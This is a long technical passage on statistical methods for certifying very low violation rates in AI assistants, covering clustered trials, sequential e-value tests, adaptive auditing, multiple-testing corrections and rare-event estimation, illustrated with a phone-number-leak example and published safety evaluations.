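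The bootstrap works if the tester resamples whole prompts, or whole families, together with all their answers. Resampling individual answers would again treat them as independent. In the example where one prompt caused all 20 leaks, 37% of the resamples omit that prompt and so contain no leaks, which shows how much the estimate depends on it. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated.

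Another approach models how leak rates vary between prompts. In a beta-binomial model, each prompt's rate comes from a Beta(a, b) distribution with mean μ = a/(a + b), and trials of the same prompt have correlation ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). A single beta distribution may fit badly if the prompts fall into distinct groups. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) therefore combines several beta distributions, and its estimates from 5 trials per task closely followed a reference based on 80.

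A hierarchical model can include other causes of variation as well. A simple version is

log[p(x) / (1 − p(x))] = β + u(x),

where u(x) is a random amount that differs between prompts. The tester can add terms for the language, the template or the version of the assistant. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used a model of this type for repeated runs on benchmarks that included SafetyBench.

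Keller and colleagues demonstrate such models, called generalized linear mixed models, on results from 22 language models. NIST reports that mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages but require more assumptions. The mixed models also separate the two kinds of variance. The language models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to each penguin question were more consistent than their answers to each fallacy question, but their scores varied more from one penguin question to the next. Repeating the penguin questions would therefore add less information. These accuracy tests produced plenty of wrong answers to fit a model to, whereas a safety test may produce almost no violations.

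### When there are no violations

When a run produces no leaks, the estimated variance is zero both between and within prompts, so the estimate of ρ is zero divided by zero. The cluster-robust standard error is also zero. The same data could come from an assistant that never leaks, one that leaks very rarely on every prompt, or one that always leaks on a few prompts the tester did not choose.

Clustering makes a clean run more likely. If the true leak rate is 0.1%, the chance that 2,000 independent answers are all clean is 14%. With 100 prompts answered 20 times each, that chance rises to 56% in a beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.3, and to 90% if ρ = 1.

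The tester therefore has to assume something about ρ, and the upper bound depends heavily on the choice.

| Assumption after 100 prompts with 20 clean answers each | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 answers are independent | 0.15% |
| ρ = 0.3, and rates follow a beta distribution | 0.52% |
| ρ = 0.3, and rates follow the least favourable distribution | 0.90% |
| ρ = 0.3, using 299 in the zero-violation formula | 1.0% |
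| Nothing about ρ; each prompt counts as one trial | 3.0% |

Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula is only a rough method, and recommends a beta-binomial or similar model instead. The rough method is too cautious here, but a clean run cannot confirm that leak rates across prompts follow a beta distribution, as the beta-binomial model assumes. In the least favourable case, about 3% of prompts leak roughly 31% of the time and the rest never do.

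The last row is the safest because it assumes only that the prompts are independent. A prompt counts as a violation if any of its 20 answers leaks. The share of such prompts is at least as high as the leak rate per answer, so an upper bound on that share is also an upper bound on the leak rate. If the prompts come in families of paraphrases, each family counts as one trial.

The tester could instead estimate ρ from an earlier version of the assistant that did leak. But a repair can change ρ. For example, ρ would go up if the repair stopped occasional leaks on many prompts but left a few prompts that always leak.

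To certify the 0.1% limit without assuming anything about ρ, the shop needs 2,995 independent requests. If it has only 100, it can restrict its claim to those requests. The 0.15% bound is then valid, and another 1,000 clean answers, spread evenly across the 100 requests, would lower it to 0.1%.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

The best-known argument for repeating prompts in safety testing is an analogy with electronics, where engineers use heat or high voltage to make hidden faults appear sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats a high sampling temperature as a similar stress. The main study tested four models on 90 AIRBench prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark. It then answered each one 100 times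 at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

In the short test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. In the long test at temperature zero, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. Broadwater multiplied these rates by 100,000 queries to predict 7,821 and 19,504 failures. The comparison depends greatly on how a failure is defined.

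| What counts as a failure | Gemma, per 100,000 | GPT-OSS, per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also answers with no clear refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent answers | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Broadwater concludes that short tests can substantially understate the risk. Repeating prompts reveals more of them that fail at least once, but it cannot explain the difference in averages, because the expected average is the same with 3 answers per prompt as with 100. Converted to the short test's scale, the long test's labels give scores of 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS. Both are too far below the original scores to be due to chance, so something else, perhaps the scoring, must have differed between the two tests.

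The predictions are also less precise than they would be if the 9,000 answers per model were independent. The 95% interval for Gemma would run from about 18,700 to 20,300 failures per 100,000 queries with independent answers, but from about 11,000 to 28,000 if all 100 answers to each prompt got the same label. The correct interval is probably closer to the second, since Larsen found that labels rarely changed at temperature zero. Broadwater resampled whole prompts to calculate error bars when comparing temperatures, but gave no interval for the predictions per 100,000 queries.

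The formula for the expected number of failures holds even if answers aren't independent, although Broadwater lists independence as an assumption. It assumes that future queries will resemble the 90 prompts. Estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, but they reflect the rate for those prompts, which may differ from the rate for others. Asking each of AIRBench's 5,694 prompts once would have taken fewer than 9,000 answers and given a better estimate of the mean.

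Raising the temperature did not always make failures more frequent. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8.

### Four of 328 prompts

The violation rate can remain unknown even when the count is exact, as in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Gizmodo reported at the time that Anthropic had tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and judged its response harmful in four cases. According to Kaur, the card also states that the model answered each prompt five times at temperature 1, which makes 1,640 answers.

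The rate per prompt is 4 in 328, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. A user receives one answer, but the card does not give the number of harmful answers. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all 1,640. If Anthropic judged the five answers together, some of the other 324 prompts may also have produced a harmful answer.

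The card reports that one of the four prompts affected about half of the sampled answers, so the failures were clustered. Anthropic could have resolved the uncertainty by publishing the number of harmful answers to each prompt.

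## Stopping early and running many tests at once

A plan of 299 trials keeps its 5% risk of false certification only if the tester checks the results once, at the end. Testers usually watch the results arrive, stop when the counts look good and otherwise carry on. They also repeat the test on dozens of relations, harm categories and model versions. Both practices give an unsafe assistant more chances to pass.

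### How looking early raises the error rate

Suppose the limit is 1% instead of the shop's 0.1%, to keep the numbers small. An assistant can pass a fixed plan with no leaks in 299 trials, at most one in 473, at most two in 628 or at most three in 773. Each plan alone keeps the risk of false certification at or below 5%, but moving to the next plan whenever the assistant fails raises that risk, as it did at the 0.1% limit.

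| Trials so far | Leaks allowed | Chance that an assistant at the limit has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |

Checking the results four times instead of once more than doubles the risk of a false positive, and the risk keeps growing with further checks. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who continuously checks an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

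In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated 20,000 studies of a reading app that had no effect, checking the results of each up to 100 times. Stopping at the first p-value below 5% produced a false positive in 37.6% of the studies. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a comparison of six equally good models at 200 points during testing. Ranking methods designed for a single check made errors in 30% to 51% of runs, although their stated error rate was 5%.

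### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a test for industrial quality control that allows a decision after every trial. The tester chooses two leak rates, here 1% and 0.1%, and keeps a running likelihood ratio for the lower rate against the higher. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each leak multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

The assistant passes if the ratio reaches an upper threshold and fails if it reaches a lower one. If α is the accepted risk of passing an assistant that leaks 1% of the time, and β the accepted risk of failing one that leaks 0.1% of the time, Wald's thresholds are

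(1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α).

With α at 5% and β at 20%, these are 16 and 0.21. A pass takes 307 clean trials, while a leak in any of the first 83 ends the test with a fail. Very unsafe assistants therefore fail quickly. One that leaks in 5% of trials has a 99% chance of failing within 83 trials.

Wald's thresholds are approximations. An upper threshold of 16 only guarantees that the risk of false certification is at most 1/16, or 6.25%, so guaranteeing at most 5% requires a threshold of 20.

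### A bet against the null hypothesis

To see why, it helps to treat the likelihood ratio as money. An e-value, as Patra and Jha explain it, is the money a bettor holds after starting with $1 and repeatedly betting that the null hypothesis is false. The odds are fair, meaning that the bettor gains nothing on average, if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the leak rate is at least 1%, and the bettor backs 0.1%. A clean trial multiplies the bettor's money by 0.999/0.99 and a leak multiplies it by 0.1. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

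0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the bettor loses money on average.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a bettor who starts with $1 in such a game has a probability of at most α of ever reaching $1/α, a result called Ville's inequality. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching $20. If the chance of getting there were more than 1 in 20, the expected final amount would be more than the initial $1, which no stopping rule can achieve in a fair game.

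The tester can therefore check after every trial, stop at any time and pass the assistant if the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly certifying it. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys such methods. In the simulation of the reading app, an e-value test reduced false positives from 37.6% to 2.2%.

The guarantee holds only if the game stays fair on every trial, whatever the earlier results. Drawing a new request at random each time keeps it fair. If the tester instead sends 20 paraphrases of one request, a few refusals make further refusals likely, so betting on them is no longer fair.

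### What the extra trials buy

Reaching $20 takes 332 clean trials, 33 more than the fixed plan. A leak adds about 254 clean trials, because it cuts the bettor's money to a tenth.

An assistant exactly at the 1% limit gets through 332 trials without a leak 3.6% of the time, compared with 5.0% for 299 trials. The 1.4-point difference allows for later chances to pass after one or more leaks. A safer assistant, which leaks 0.1% of the time, has a 74% chance of passing the 299-trial plan. With the bet, its chance of passing is 72% by trial 332, 90% by trial 587 and 96% by trial 842.

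The bet doesn't necessarily save many trials. It needs about 445 on average for this assistant, while a fixed plan of 473 trials that allows one leak would pass the assistant 92% of the time. The bet's advantage is that the tester doesn't have to guess in advance how many leaks to allow. In other settings, the bet can be much less likely than a fixed test to detect a real effect. When the reading app had a small real effect, the e-value test detected it by 200 pupils per group in 21% of studies, while a fixed test planned for 200 pupils per group would have detected it in 52%.

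A tester who commits to a maximum number of trials can use a threshold below 20, as *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains. With a maximum of 299 trials, the threshold falls to about 14.90, which the sequential test can reach only if all 299 trials pass, so it is then the same as the fixed plan.

The choice of bet also matters. A bettor who backs 0.1% loses money in the long run on any assistant that leaks more than about 0.39% of the time, so an assistant that leaks 0.5% of the time would lose the bettor money even though it is within the limit. The tester could instead put 50 cents on 0.1% and 50 cents on 0.5%. The combined game is still fair, and this assistant would eventually pass, but a clean run would have to last 387 trials to pass.

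To estimate a rate, the tester can bet against every possible value and keep the values that no bet has rejected. This produces a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. After 1,000 trials without a failure, betting that the true rate is a tenth of each candidate value gives an upper limit of 0.33%, compared with 0.30% from the fixed-sample formula.

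Some confidence sequences are much wider than others when the failure rate is near zero. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an interval whose width depends only on the number of answers and the confidence level. At 95% confidence, its formula would require about 32,300 clean answers to certify a 1% limit.

### When results decide which prompt comes next

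Testers also use early results to choose later prompts, so the observed leak rate depends on their choices as well as on the assistant. Suppose 10% of the requests in the pool come from someone posing as a courier, and the assistant leaks in reply to 2% of these and 0.1% of the others. Its leak rate for the pool is 0.29%. If the tester notices the weakness and uses courier requests for half of all trials, the observed rate will be about 1.05%.

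*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) separates the target distribution, which defines the rate, from the sampling policy, which determines where data are collected. The tester multiplies each result by its request type's share of the target and divides by the probability of selecting that type. A leak to a "courier" then counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 of a leak, and any other leak counts as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average is again 0.29%. This works even if the probabilities change after every trial, provided the tester fixes them before each draw, records them and never gives any part of the target a probability of zero. A red team that picks prompts by intuition has no known selection probabilities, so its results can't be reweighted.

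*CELEUS* (2026), published in June, applies such weights to a fixed pool of N prompts. A cheap prediction of every prompt's score, often based on a smaller model, fills in for the prompts that nobody has judged yet. At each step the method picks a prompt with probability q, favouring those where the prediction seems unreliable, and calculates

(known scores + predicted scores for the rest)/N + (true score − predicted score)/(Nq).

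The second term corrects prediction errors on average, so bad predictions slow the method down but don't make it invalid. Betting on these values produces a confidence sequence for the pool's average score. The experiments measured how many judged prompts each method needed before its 95% interval narrowed to 5 percentage points.

| Test set | Betting with uniform sampling | *CELEUS* | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
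| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News (news topics) | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |
| RealToxicityPrompts (toxic text) | 745.5 | 529 | 29% |

In a simulation designed to expose the problem, an earlier adaptive method, Cer-Eval, produced 95% intervals that missed the true value 16.1% of the time when it stopped, compared with 2.1% for the new method.

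The toxicity result may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers chose one setting after trying five on the same data. The method reduces how many outputs need judging, but not necessarily how many the model must generate, because in the main experiments the researchers used the tested model's outputs for the whole pool to decide which ones to judge.

For the shop, the bigger problem is precision. The average toxicity score was 4.7%, so an interval 5 points wide would be of little use for certifying a limit of 0.1%. A claim about future customers also needs an allowance for the pool being only a sample of their requests. With half of the 5% error risk set aside for this, the allowance is

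√(ln 80 / 2N).

For a pool of 1,000 requests, it is 4.7 points no matter how many of them the tester judges. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take a pool of about 2.2 million requests.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes beat their adaptive rules. If some questions are very unlikely to be selected, their weights are large, and the bettor has to make smaller bets to avoid losing everything on one result.

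### Auditing for a weak spot

Zhou and colleagues, whose paper appeared in May 2026, gave up on the average and asked whether the system has a failure mode. They define this as a group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of the total and on which the average score is below a threshold q. Two null hypotheses compete:

- The model's null: every group of at least that size scores q or higher.
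- The auditor's null: after at most m trials, every group the auditor selects scores below q.

The auditor uses past results to choose a group, draws a case from it at random and bets that the system will do badly. If the bets reach $20, the auditor rejects the model's null and the system fails. After m trials, a second set of bets begins, on the system doing well. If those reach $20 first, the system passes. The researchers prove that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's null before trial m, because the auditor might still find a failure.

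The first experiment simulated a system that answered science questions well except in chemistry. The paper's best method adjusted the size of its bets as results came in and spread its money over different starting times, since the auditor may need a while to find the weak group. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts details such as housing problems from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The auditor learned to sample the less accurate of the 28 categories more often, without being given their accuracies (the rank correlation between sampling frequency and accuracy was −0.84).

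Failing a system can take far fewer trials than passing it. Suppose the shop's auditor suspects that the model leaks to fake couriers 10% of the time and bets on that rate against the 1% limit. Two leaks in the first 18 trials would be enough to reject the hypothesis that the leak rate is at most 1%. To pass the model by betting on a 0.1% rate, the auditor would need at least 332 trials after trial m.

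A pass is also weak evidence unless the auditor is good at finding failures. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a failure mode. Rejecting the auditor's null hypothesis shows only that at least one group the auditor selected after trial m was not failing. The paper proves that a pass implies general robustness only in the limit of large m, and only if the auditor is certain to find any failure mode eventually.

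The guarantee for a fail also requires the auditor to draw from groups that make up a share ε of the inputs, which was 5% in the experiments. If a language model or a person writes the test cases, the result applies to the cases they tend to write, and the failing group may be much rarer among real users. A request that always causes a leak but makes up only one in 1,000 inputs wouldn't count as a failure mode by itself.

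### Many relations, categories and versions

Suppose the tester tests 40 metamorphic relations and the assistant satisfies all of them. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms is two, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the tester reports a relation as failing only if its p-value is at most 0.125%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests depend on one another. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 5%/m, and reports the relations with the k smallest p-values.

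Suppose the six smallest of the 40 p-values are 0.04%, 0.21%, 0.30%, 0.49%, 2.1% and 3.8%, and the rest are above 5%. Without a correction, the tester reports six failures. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the tester reports four, because 0.49% is below 4 × 0.125%. With Bonferroni, the tester reports one.

Patra and Jha compared these rules in simulated studies with 20 outcomes, 3 of which had a real effect.

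| Rule | Chance of any false alarm | Average share of false alarms | Real effects found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.3% | 21.8% | 2.43 |
| Bonferroni | 4.2% | 2.2% | 1.27 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 10.9% | 4.2% | 1.54 |

Controlling the share of false alarms suits a search for faults. People will read the reported failures anyway, so a few false alarms waste some time, while a missed fault may reach customers. The standard procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. An e-value version works for any relationship between the tests but is much stricter. With 20 tests, it requires an e-value of at least 400 to report a single failure.

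In certification, the tester should limit the chance of passing any unsafe category. If the tester limited only the share of false passes to 5%, an average of one in 20 passed categories could still be unsafe. To keep the chance of any false pass to 5% across 20 harm categories, each with a 1% limit on its failure rate, every bound needs 99.75% confidence. This raises the number of clean trials from 299 to 597 per category, or 11,940 in total.

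A pooled test needs only 299 clean trials, but it bounds just the average violation rate across categories. If the categories are equally common, one could have a violation rate of almost 20% while the average stayed below 1%. Hait calculates that separate guarantees for J equally weighted categories require at least about J times as many trials as one pooled guarantee.

The tester doesn't need the correction if the only claim is that all 20 categories are below the limit and a failure in any one of them blocks the launch. If any category is unsafe, the assistant can be wrongly certified only if that category passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. So 299 trials without a violation are enough for each category. But an assistant with a violation rate of 0.1% in every category would get through all 5,980 trials without a violation only 0.25% of the time, so a realistic plan has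 to include more trials and allow some violations.

Testing successive model versions raises the same problem. If a developer tests ten versions that are all exactly at the 1% limit, using 299 new trials for each, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep the total risk of a false pass at 5%, the developer can allow 2.5% for the first version and halve the allowance for each later one. The first version then needs 368 clean trials, the second 437 and the third 505. With e-values, each version has to start again from $1, because money won on an old version is not evidence about a new one.

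A tester running several versions side by side can still save trials by stopping each one as soon as its own result is clear. *Rank Confidence Sequences* reports a simulation of testing whether each model was among the best few. Stopping each model separately took 22% of the full evaluation, compared with 84% when testing stopped for all models at once.

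## Estimating violation rates too low to see in ordinary samples

A shop that answers millions of requests may need to limit its violation rate to far below 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent trials without a violation. At the prices in the earlier example, 300,000 answers would cost $6,000 to collect and judge, and 300,000 new requests would cost $600,000 to write and check. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such rates from a few thousand trials. These methods all still need a judge that makes very few errors.

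A violation can be rare because few prompts cause it or because few answers to any one prompt contain it. The tester has to search for unusual prompts in the first case and for unusual answers to an ordinary prompt in the second. Most methods handle only one of these cases.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes violations more common and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws samples from an alternative distribution, Q, instead of the real one, P, and gives each violation a weight of P/Q. If h(s) is 1 when sample s is a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated violation rate from k samples is

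(1/k) Σ h(sᵢ) × P(sᵢ)/Q(sᵢ).

A sample can be a prompt or an answer. The weights work like those that correct for sending too many "courier" requests.

Suppose the assistant begins 1 in 10,000 of its answers to a certain request with "The", and leaks the number in a tenth of those, so its leak rate for this request is 1 in 100,000. The tester alters the model so that it begins with "The" half the time and otherwise behaves as before. In 1,000 answers, about 500 begin with "The" and about 50 of those leak. Each leak has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Its standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.3 million answers to be as precise.

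The main danger is that the altered model may miss a kind of violation. Suppose the assistant also leaks in 9 of every 100,000 answers that begin with "Sorry", by repeating the number while declining to share it. The true leak rate is now 1 in 10,000. But the altered model gives only about 500 answers that begin with "Sorry", and there is a 96% chance that none of them leaks. The tester then still gets an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low but looks precise because its standard error is only about 14%. In the other 4% of cases, a single leak has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 500. The estimate is correct on average over many repeated tests, but hardly any single test would give a figure close to the true rate.

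If the altered model never began with "Sorry", the estimate would be too low on average as well, because the formula works only if Q gives every possible violation some probability. A common safeguard, defensive sampling, is to draw a share of the samples from the original distribution. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10. However, the overlooked leaks may appear only in that tenth of the samples, at their original rate.

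### Low-probability estimation

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced low-probability estimation for language models, the task of estimating how often a model produces a given output on a precisely specified distribution of prompts when that output is too rare for random sampling to find. Webb and colleagues had studied the same problem for image classifiers in 2019.

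The experiments used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, at temperature zero. The prompts were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or unrelated English words, and the rare event was the model producing one particular token next. To learn the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They kept tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

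Two of the methods used importance sampling over prompts. One sampled prompt tokens more often if they tended to raise the target token's score. The other took a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time. Two other methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations or scores, without looking for a prompt that triggered the event. The better of these, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, so n real activations give n² synthetic ones. It assumes the two parts are independent.

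Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but it fails when nobody can find a triggering prompt. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Finding a prompt with a given hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero, although the probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Importance sampling would fail for the same reason on a model that misbehaved only after a secret password.

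Their ranking also relied on the true probabilities, which a real tester would not know. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which their error measure could not score, so they used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a measure that can score zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when the measure penalised underestimates heavily. A safety tester might prefer it for that reason, but it does not guarantee that the true rate is below its estimate.

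### Reaching a rare event in steps

Parulekar and Liu's method uses splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied splitting to models accessible only through prompts and measured how often the models wrote far too much.

They sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 10% with the longest answers, which set the first length threshold. They then made small random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the answer stayed above the threshold, until they had 1,000 prompts again. The 10% of these with the longest answers set the next threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final set reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about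 1 in 3,000. This method took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer.

Splitting needs a score that rises before the violation occurs. An answer of 8,000 tokens is partway to one of 20,000, but it is less obvious which refusals are close to leaking a phone number. The method also assumes that a prompt always gets the same answer, but the researchers ran Sonnet and GPT-5.4 with random sampling.

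The prompts were strings of 40 tokens picked at random from another model's vocabulary, so they did not resemble real requests. The estimates depended heavily on which vocabulary was used. For one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, the estimate was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of rates in real use.

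### Five nines on school arithmetic

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling over prompts to measure low error rates. "Five nines" means being right 99.999% of the time. The researchers varied the names and numbers in nine templates for school arithmetic problems, making about 100,000 questions from each, and tested three small models.

The errors were concentrated in a few questions. On one template, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was two-sevenths. The method exploits this by starting with random questions, then sampling the names and numbers from wrongly answered questions more often, and repeating this ten times. If the early samples contain no errors, the method continues to sample at random.

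For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method needed 156 times fewer questions than random sampling on one template but no fewer on another. Kim and colleagues reported savings only for settings in which about 99% of the 99% confidence intervals contained the true error rate. They could check this because they had already calculated that rate from a large pool of stored answers. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't discard the settings that give misleading intervals.

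This study also counted an error only when the majority vote among several answers, up to 24, was wrong. Voting removes the occasional failures that matter for the shop, and the researchers expect their method to work less well for single answers. The lowest error rate they discuss, 0.025%, is still 25 times what "five nines" allows. When a model made no errors, they reported an upper limit of 0.00053%, the ordinary binomial limit for a million clean trials.

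### Rare answers to one prompt

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a few months before Wu and Hilton's paper, addressed a more general problem that includes rare answers to a fixed prompt. The method generates many answers in parallel, one token at a time. After each token, a trained function predicts which partial answers are likely to end in the outcome of interest. The method then copies the promising ones and drops others, recording weights that correct for this selection. Multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an estimate of the outcome's probability.

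The estimate is correct on average even if the function predicts badly. But a bad function may drop the partial answers that would have led to a violation, so an individual estimate can be far too low, as in the "Sorry" example.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing answers from an unsafe version of the tested model. They make this version by shifting the model's internal activations towards compliance, which requires access to its weights. To keep it close to the original, they mix the two models' token probabilities or let the original model finish the answer after the first few tokens. With 1,000 answers per prompt, their estimates mostly agreed with the rates in 10,000 ordinary answers. Across their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling.

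The comparison for harmful requests left out requests that got no harmful answers in 10,000, so it doesn't test the method at rates far below 1 in 10,000, and some of the estimates were much lower than that. In one experiment, Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer with probability 5 × 10⁻¹² to the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ to one rewording.

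A metamorphic test with 50 answers to each version would probably miss this difference, because there is a 93% chance that none of the answers would be harmful. The lower figure needs caution because it may mean either that Phi-4 almost never gives a harmful answer to the original question, or that the unsafe version rarely produces the harmful answers that Phi-4 would give.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

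Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, consider both kinds of rarity together. They estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then forecast the probability for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

Let r(n) be the violation rate that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln r(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that the tester estimates from the ten riskiest prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect this pattern, but it does not guarantee it.

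Suppose one in 100 of the shop's requests has a leak rate of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 0.1%. If r(n) is the leak rate that one request in n reaches or exceeds, then −ln r(n) falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, as n rises from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n, one request in 10,000 has a leak rate of at least 0.56%, and one in 100,000 has a rate of at least 2.1%.

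Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a tester can calculate without sampling, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their estimates were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5.

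The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which would not hold for an attacker who adapts to the model. And they assume that the riskiest tested prompts resemble the still riskier ones that the test missed. If one request in 100,000 always causes a leak and the rest never do, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing only requests that never cause one, which gives the tester no trend to extrapolate.

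### Adding up harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the violation rate for one prompt, with no sampling error. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree, with a branch for each possible next token, and the token probabilities give the probability of reaching any point in it. If software finds one harmful branch with a probability of 3 in a million and a separate one with a probability of 1 in a million, the violation rate is at least 4 in a million, because any harmful branches it has not found can only add to the total.

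The software prioritizes branches that seem both likely and harmful. A poor search makes the bound less useful but never invalid, and further searching can only raise it. Nazeri and colleagues assume that later text cannot undo harm, so the software can count the whole probability of a branch as soon as its beginning is harmful. If later text could make the answer acceptable, the bound might be too high.

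One study showed that Llama 3.2 3B, at one setting, had at least a 1.3 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about robbing a bank. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens produced about 35 short answers, none harmful, which gave an upper bound of 10%. The true rate could be anywhere between these bounds. Across the study's main tables, the upper bounds from ordinary sampling ranged from about 4% to 28%.

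### Why certification needs an upper bound

A lower bound on the violation rate can refute a safety claim. If the maximum acceptable rate for the question about robbing a bank were 1 in a million, Llama 3.2 3B would exceed it. But a low lower bound can't support such a claim. The model may produce harmful answers through branches that the search never reached, so the true rate could be 50% even if the lower bound were 1 in a billion.

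In principle, the same tree could give an upper bound on the violation rate. The tester would add up the probabilities of complete answers known to be harmless and subtract the total from 1. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the tester would need harmless answers that account for more than 99.999% of the total probability. Even if every token in a 50-token answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.5%. The tester would therefore need to check an enormous number of answers, unless the model could give only very short replies, such as "yes" or "no".

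Importance sampling also gives a lower bound more easily than an upper one. The estimate is never negative and its average is no higher than the true rate, so by Markov's inequality it can be 20 or more times the true rate at most 5% of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower bound, even if the alternative distribution misses some violations. Multiplying it by 20 does not give an upper bound, because nothing limits how far below the true rate it can fall.

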